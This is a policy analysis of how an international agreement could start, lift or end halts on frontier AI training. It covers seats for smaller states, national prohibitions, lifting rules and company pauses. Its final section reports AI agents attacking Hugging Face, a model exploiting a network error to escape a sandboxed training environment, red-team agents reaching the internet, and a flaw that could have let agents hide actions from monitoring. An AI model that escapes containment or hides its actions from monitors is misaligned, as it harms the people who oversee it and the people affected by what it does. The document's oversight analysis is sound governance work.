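Most countries have neither a chokepoint nor a large market. Miailhe proposes that they and the middle powers pool computing budgets and expertise in a joint project, which he thinks would give them leverage and a more legitimate place in verification. If the project trained frontier models, its members would have a frontier developer of their own and the same reasons to resist a halt as other states that have one. Pooling money for testing instead would avoid that problem.

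### Seats and rights

A halt agreement could include these states in several ways. The examples below assume 190 states without frontier developers.

| Device | What it gives a state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating seat | A full vote for a limited term | Long waits between terms |
| Regional constituency | A permanent share in one seat | Neighbours may disagree |
| Double majority | A block on decisions that most members oppose | Frontier states can block too |
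| Observer status | A place in the room, perhaps a right to speak | No vote, and often no secret evidence |
| Right to request a determination | The power to make the deciding body examine a model | Frivolous requests |
| Right to see the evidence | A way to check the finding | Leaks of sealed tasks |

With ten rotating seats and two-year terms, each state would serve for two years in every 38, so it could easily be without a seat during the only dispute that mattered to it.

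States can avoid the wait by forming constituencies that each share one representative, as most members of the International Monetary Fund do on its executive board. Suppose ten constituencies have 19 members each, and each representative votes as a majority of the group decides. Ten states can control a constituency and six constituencies can win a vote, so as few as 60 of the 190 states could decide the outcome. An East Asian representative might also have to speak for both a country that sells chips and one that is only worried about what the chips make possible.

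The timing of observers' entry matters as much as whether they join. Schwab and colleagues cite the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. None of the 11 non-member countries that helped negotiate it were African. Ghana and Cameroon joined the Council's AI committee as observers in 2025, after negotiators had adopted the text. Observers of a halt agreement would need to be present while the drafters choose the trigger and the pass mark.

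A right to request a determination would be more useful to a small state than an occasional seat on the council. The inspectorate would have to test the model and publish a finding, regardless of who sat on the council. If each of the 190 states could demand one week-long test a year, the inspectorate would need almost four teams working all year. If each request needed ten signatures, and each state could sign only one request a year, there would be at most 19 tests a year.

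Access to the evidence would help states use that right well. In the earlier council example, state B cast the deciding vote, and its view depended on whether the rival's testers had given the model forbidden hints. With the test records, B could check for hints itself, and so could states without a seat. Showing the records to 190 governments would risk leaks, but each of the ten constituencies could appoint one expert to read them in a secure room. The deciding body would then have to answer the experts' objections in writing.

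### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

States with a say in choosing triggers would probably start from their own laws. In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues mapped those laws for 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Taiwan. Five researchers searched official texts adopted or published by 30 July, including binding law, guidance, strategies and bills. They recorded rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found no rule, they recorded that as a result. Language models helped with most of the extraction, and a researcher checked every entry against the original text.

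The researchers found 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 address a use of AI, such as making sexual images of children, and 13 address a harmful outcome. Only 24 address a capability, meaning what a system can do regardless of how anyone uses it. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of those 24. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions.

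None of the 127 defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. When several jurisdictions address the same danger, they describe it differently. On loss of control, for example, Emirati ethics principles rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, guidelines from the Australian state of New South Wales call for kill switches, and India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.

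Negotiators would therefore find very little national law to copy into a capability trigger, and would have to define the ability, the test and the pass mark largely from scratch. Existing rules on testing usually name a kind of test without specifying what counts as passing it. Only two of the 136 testing provisions call for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the test a trigger for biological weapons would need.

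The European Union and South Korea are the only jurisdictions in the study that combine a definition with a numerical threshold, but their rules differ. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below South Korea's of 10²⁶. Exceeding the EU's threshold only creates a presumption, whereas South Korea also requires the model to be state of the art and to meet a severity test.

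The low count does not show that these governments would oppose capability triggers. A country that trains no frontier models gains little from forbidding its own companies to build dangerous ones. The researchers also left out defence and national security, where rules on weapons-related abilities are most likely to be, and they warn against generalising from their sample. States may even find it easier to agree on a trigger when few of them have their own law to defend.

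Courts and police already know how to enforce prohibitions on use, but they generally have to wait until somebody has misused the system. Testers can look for a capability before release, and many of these jurisdictions have started to build the means to do so. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI, although only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. A halt agreement could make use of the other ten without changing their powers at home, by requiring the inspectorate to test a model whenever one of them submits a worrying report about it.

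## Lifting a halt or reversing a finding

The institutes that can request a test may report months later that a halted model never reached the trigger, or that its developer has since made it safe to train. An agreement needs a separate procedure for each claim. A halt can also end because its term runs out or a state leaves the agreement.

### Four ways to end a halt

| Act | What somebody must show | Who could decide |
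|---|---|---|
| Correcting a finding | The evidence did not support the finding | Reviewers who took no part in the test |
| Lifting a halt | Safeguards now control the danger | Technical staff certify the safeguards; states accept the remaining risk |
| Letting a halt expire | Only that the date has passed | Nobody |
| Withdrawing from the agreement | A reason, which the leaving state usually judges for itself | The leaving state |

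Correcting a finding means re-examining the evidence behind it. In the running example, the model solved 91 of 160 retest tasks with the rival's tools. That put the probability that it met the 50% mark at about 96%, above the 75% the agreement required. Suppose reviewers discover that 30 of those tasks had leaked into the developer's training data, and that the model solved 28 of them. Without the leaked tasks, the model solved 63 of 130, and the probability falls to about 36%. The reviewers should cancel the finding and let training resume, even if nobody has shown that the model is safe. They also need the power to correct the opposite error, where the trigger was reached but not declared, for example because a tester ignored valid successes.

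Lifting a halt depends on what has changed since the finding. Another test of the same model will seldom help, because the model normally keeps the ability that set off the halt. The developer may have found a way to control it, or software companies may have fixed the flaws it could exploit. Let *r* be the probability that the danger remains, *F* the harm from continuing a needless halt and *M* the harm from restarting too soon. Restarting is the less harmful choice when

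*r* < *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The fraction is the same as in the rule for starting a halt, so if *M* is nine times *F*, lifting the halt requires more than 90% confidence that the danger is over. By the same reasoning, an agreement that requires a 75% probability of danger before halting would allow a restart with just over 25% confidence in the safeguards. Few governments would defend that in public. They could set a stricter standard for restarting, but they would need a reason to weigh the two harms differently once training had stopped.

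A developer could also get past a strict standard by applying repeatedly. If each request has an independent 5% chance of wrongly succeeding, a developer that applies monthly has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. Limiting it to two requests a year would reduce that chance to about 10%, which is a good reason to copy the EU's six-month wait between reassessment requests. The wait should not apply to corrections, since a developer that finds leaked tasks should be able to report them immediately.

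Expiry requires no evidence, so it suits a provisional halt that is in place until a better test is available. It is riskier for a confirmed halt, because the danger may well outlast the expiry date. If a state withdraws, the halt still binds the others, though they may see little point in continuing without that state.

### How the default changes a veto

Suppose the United States and China are the only members, and they review a halt on one American developer every six months. If both must agree to lift the halt, China can prolong it indefinitely by refusing. If both must agree to renew it, the United States can end it at the next review by refusing. Each state has a veto under either rule, so which one benefits depends on whether the halt continues or ends when they disagree.

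Now suppose the United States and China decide independently whether they want to continue the halt. If the danger has passed, there is a 10% chance that the United States does and a 50% chance that China does, since the halt gives it time to catch up. If the danger remains, the chances are 50% and 95%. These figures are invented.

| Rule at the review | Danger has passed but the halt continues | Danger remains but the halt ends |
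|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to lift | 55% | 2.5% |
| Both must agree to renew | 5% | 52.5% |
| Inspectorate's finding stands unless both reject it | 10% | 7.5% |

When both must agree to lift a halt, it ends in 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of cases where the danger has passed, and continues unnecessarily in the other 55%. When both must agree to renew a halt, it continues in 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, of cases where it is still necessary, and wrongly lapses in the other 52.5%.

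The last row avoids that choice by basing the default on the evidence. An inspectorate that is right 90% of the time certifies whether the danger remains, and the two states can overturn its finding only if both agree. Both errors stay at or below 10%. The 90% assumption is the weak point, because judging safeguards is harder than counting solved tasks. If the inspectorate were right only 60% of the time, the errors would rise to 25% and 22.5%.

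The MIRI draft is closer to this arrangement than to either consensus rule, because its technical body decides when a paused run is safe to resume. But the draft also gives individual states vetoes, which undo much of the benefit.

### How eight treaty regimes end

Finke examined when states should relax or end limits on AI development, which he says drafters have mostly neglected. He assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps the computation used to train a model. In his scenario, some states outside the agreement have a much weaker but still real ability to build frontier AI. No party can remotely switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a damaged reputation.

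He expects the limit to rise in steps. A relaxation condition is a condition for raising it, and a termination condition is one for ending the agreement. He surveyed eight regimes to see how other treaties handle this.

| Regime | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and successors | START 15 years, New START 10; both extendable by five | Russia suspended its part in New START, which has since expired |
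| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years at least; then one party's notice could end it for all | Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first | North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Nobody has left |
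| Paris Agreement | No end date | The United States gave notice twice |
| Vienna Convention on ozone and Montreal Protocol | No end date | Nobody has left |

None of the eight treaties sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. That is understandable for nuclear or biological weapons, which most parties never expect to be safe. But if the members of an AI halt hope to resume training one day, they would have to write a clause for ending the halt once it has achieved its purpose, with almost no precedent to follow.

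### Finke's standards and grades

Finke compares possible relaxation conditions by four standards:

- **Accuracy:** the condition holds only if the risk has really fallen, even when companies or states try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** all parties can tell whether the condition holds.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

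He ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In ranking them, he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from AI. His grades are qualitative judgments.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
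| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the condition to a later decision | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition for lifting the limits gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. An expiry date is easy to check but unrelated to safety, and developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use the last months to prepare larger runs. An incident count seems more relevant, but a medium grade for its accuracy still seems generous. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents, and a period without incidents with restricted models is poor evidence that stronger models would be safe.

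"Preparedness", the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. One of Finke's examples shows why it is hard to certify. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a body that had lifted a halt after the private test would have relied on a safeguard that soon failed.

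### Why Finke would not leave it to experts

Finke gives two reasons why states might not accept the judgment of a council of AI safety experts on whether preparedness is sufficient to relax the limits. States may weigh the dangers differently from the council and from one another, for example by caring more about mass unemployment than about AI that escapes human control. They may also be more or less cautious than the council about the same danger. States that foresee such disagreements will regard the council as a constraint on their sovereignty and be less likely to join.

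Both are good reasons not to let experts decide how much risk to accept, but they are much weaker reasons not to let experts decide whether a developer has met a condition that states have already adopted. Finke also allows for a council that judges narrower questions of this kind, such as whether a developer can prove that its system will not produce certain outputs.

Finke's example of a broad question also shows how much the wording matters. The council would estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, and the agreement would end if that chance were "substantially lower with the agreement in place". Taken literally, this wording would end the limits because they were working. He presumably meant the reverse, but if a treaty contained the same mistake, a state that wanted to resume training would have a real argument for doing so.

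### Testing the five-year plan

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing its restrictions and determine whether developers have met them. The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and they require the parties' approval. If the parties cannot agree on any conditions, they may jointly decide to extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

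The plan sensibly imposes limits first and leaves time to work out when to relax them, but the problem is that the whole agreement lapses by default. The extension also needs agreement, so a state can end the agreement by rejecting both the proposed conditions and the extension. This matches the rule in the two-state example that both must agree to renew. The state most eager to resume training has the least reason to accept any conditions.

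The number of parties makes this worse. NATO has 32 members, so adding China makes 33. If each independently had a 98% chance of accepting a set of conditions, all 33 would accept only about 51% of the time. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead. A group of only the United States and China would be much easier to satisfy, but either could still end the agreement by refusing.

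Finke already expects the compute limit to rise gradually when conditions are met. A better default for failed talks would be a similarly gradual rise, perhaps doubling the limit each year until the parties agree. A state would then gain something by refusing to agree, but it could not remove every restriction at once. For a capability-triggered halt, the equivalent might be permission to resume small runs under inspection.

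Five years is also a long time to keep a compute limit fixed, because models would keep improving under it, as Finke acknowledges. At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the limit after five years would produce a model as capable as one from a run 243 times larger at the start. Research might slow under the agreement, but the organisation would still need the power to lower the limit while it worked on the conditions for raising it.

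Finke bases the four months' notice on the case of an outside state that obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took around four months to build, so the parties would have time to stay ahead. But a frontier state that left during a capability-triggered halt would already have its data centres and a saved copy of the model, so it could resume training on the day its notice expired.

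The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a partial answer. A state engaged in armed conflict cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. A halt agreement could similarly keep a state bound by any halt that began before it gave notice of withdrawal. States might fear a permanent halt, so they would accept this rule only if they had a realistic way to get a halt lifted.

Finke suggests that limits based directly on capability might need no condition for relaxing them, because they would capture the danger without a proxy. That would be true of a trigger that takes safeguards into account. But if the trigger depends on ability alone, a well-controlled model stays above the threshold indefinitely, and somebody must still be able to lift the halt.

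### Scientific consensus and public support

The Superintelligence Statement, an open letter published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The letter is a political appeal, so it understandably gives no procedure for deciding when these conditions are met. If they were used as a rule for lifting a ban, somebody would have to certify each one, and the ban would continue until both were certified.

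No existing body is clearly suited to judge whether there is a scientific consensus. The resolution founding the UN's scientific panel contains no voting rule, and the International AI Safety Report's original procedure would let the chair alone certify a consensus even if there were none.

A survey would involve more people in the judgment, but its result would depend on whom the organisers counted as scientists. Suppose 60% of those surveyed work for AI companies, and 80% of the company staff think development is safe, compared with 50% of the others. Overall support is 68%, enough to meet a two-thirds threshold. If the organisers give the two groups equal weight, support is 65% and the ban continues. Finke recommends surveying experts in the United States and China about AI risks and remedies, but expects that a survey now would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

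The MIRI draft has a similar gap. Its conditions for ending the agreement, as Finke quotes them, include an "established consensus" about how well methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a global AI project that proceeds with "due caution". An independent survey could help determine whether the first condition is met, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as established.

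Public support is easier to measure but harder to define, because a legislature, a referendum and an opinion poll might produce different results. It is also unclear which public counts. If each state certified its own public's support, China could prolong the ban by reporting that its citizens were unconvinced, and outsiders could not easily check this because China has no competitive elections. A single worldwide poll would avoid that veto, but governments would be very unlikely to let a polling company decide a matter of national security.

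Requiring public support also makes sense for only some decisions. It is reasonable for deciding whether humanity should build superintelligence at all, but would be strange for cancelling a finding that rested on leaked test tasks, because public opinion has no bearing on whether the test was flawed. States could ask their legislatures to approve the general conditions for lifting halts and leave individual cases to a technical body.

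### Companies that restarted their own training

The halts that have begun and ended so far were voluntary pauses by companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI said in August that it then considered each type of work separately and let some resume under stronger controls. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

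OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, saying it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended. It restarted a large run on 28 August and explained four days later that new safety and security requirements were in place. Smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

The next pause began on 20 September, after a model exploited a network error to get out of a training environment that was meant to have no internet access. OpenAI resumed frontier training and internal use of the models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

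| Pause | Length | Published grounds for restarting | Named approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training of models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | None |
| OpenAI, large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | None |
| OpenAI, frontier training and internal use | 20 September to 1 October | Attack tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | None |
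| Anthropic, pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks' delay | None reported | None |

OpenAI gave the most detail about the October restart. It had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from isolated machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses. OpenAI also said the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing" their activity. That is useful evidence, but a difficult route could still be dangerous if a capable model had weeks to find it. An outside body deciding whether to lift a halt would want the agents to attack again after the repairs and someone other than OpenAI to check the result.

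Outside checks were incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed weaknesses they had found in a separate review of OpenAI earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

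The restart was also partial. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will keep internet access blocked during frontier training until it considers its safeguards adequate. The company says it will restore access when improvements "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it has not described those improvements. Lifting one restriction at a time sensibly limits the damage from a mistake, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the condition for restoring access had been met.

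Three days before the restart, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines arguing that companies should have to document a run's safety before continuing it. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would therefore stay stopped unless all of them agreed to continue. The rule is cautious on paper, but everyone with a veto works for the company, which loses money while training is stopped. In an October post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), OpenAI said it uses safety cases to decide whether training can proceed. It did not say in the post who approved the safety case for the restart.

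Less is public about Anthropic. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said it had decided to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, and that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Like an expiring halt, a delay of fixed length can end without anyone showing that a danger has passed.

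The companies may have had good evidence that they did not publish, so none of this shows that they restarted too soon. But a rival deciding whether to stay paused would have had only their statements to rely on, and OpenAI announced only on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. An agreement could require whoever lifts a halt to sign the decision and publish the grounds before training resumes.

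OpenAI has since proposed a more general rule for lifting restrictions. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how far AI can surpass people. He said these limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases", as quoted in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. At the first, they would have to show that they could monitor the model well enough.

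This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a lifting rule should. Measuring the thresholds would be harder. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

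The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could certify the safeguards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the plan and thinks OpenAI's guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but is unsure they would be enough. The new body could at least compare evidence across laboratories. If it also approved restarts, its founders would be judging one another's models, each knowing that the others might later judge its own.
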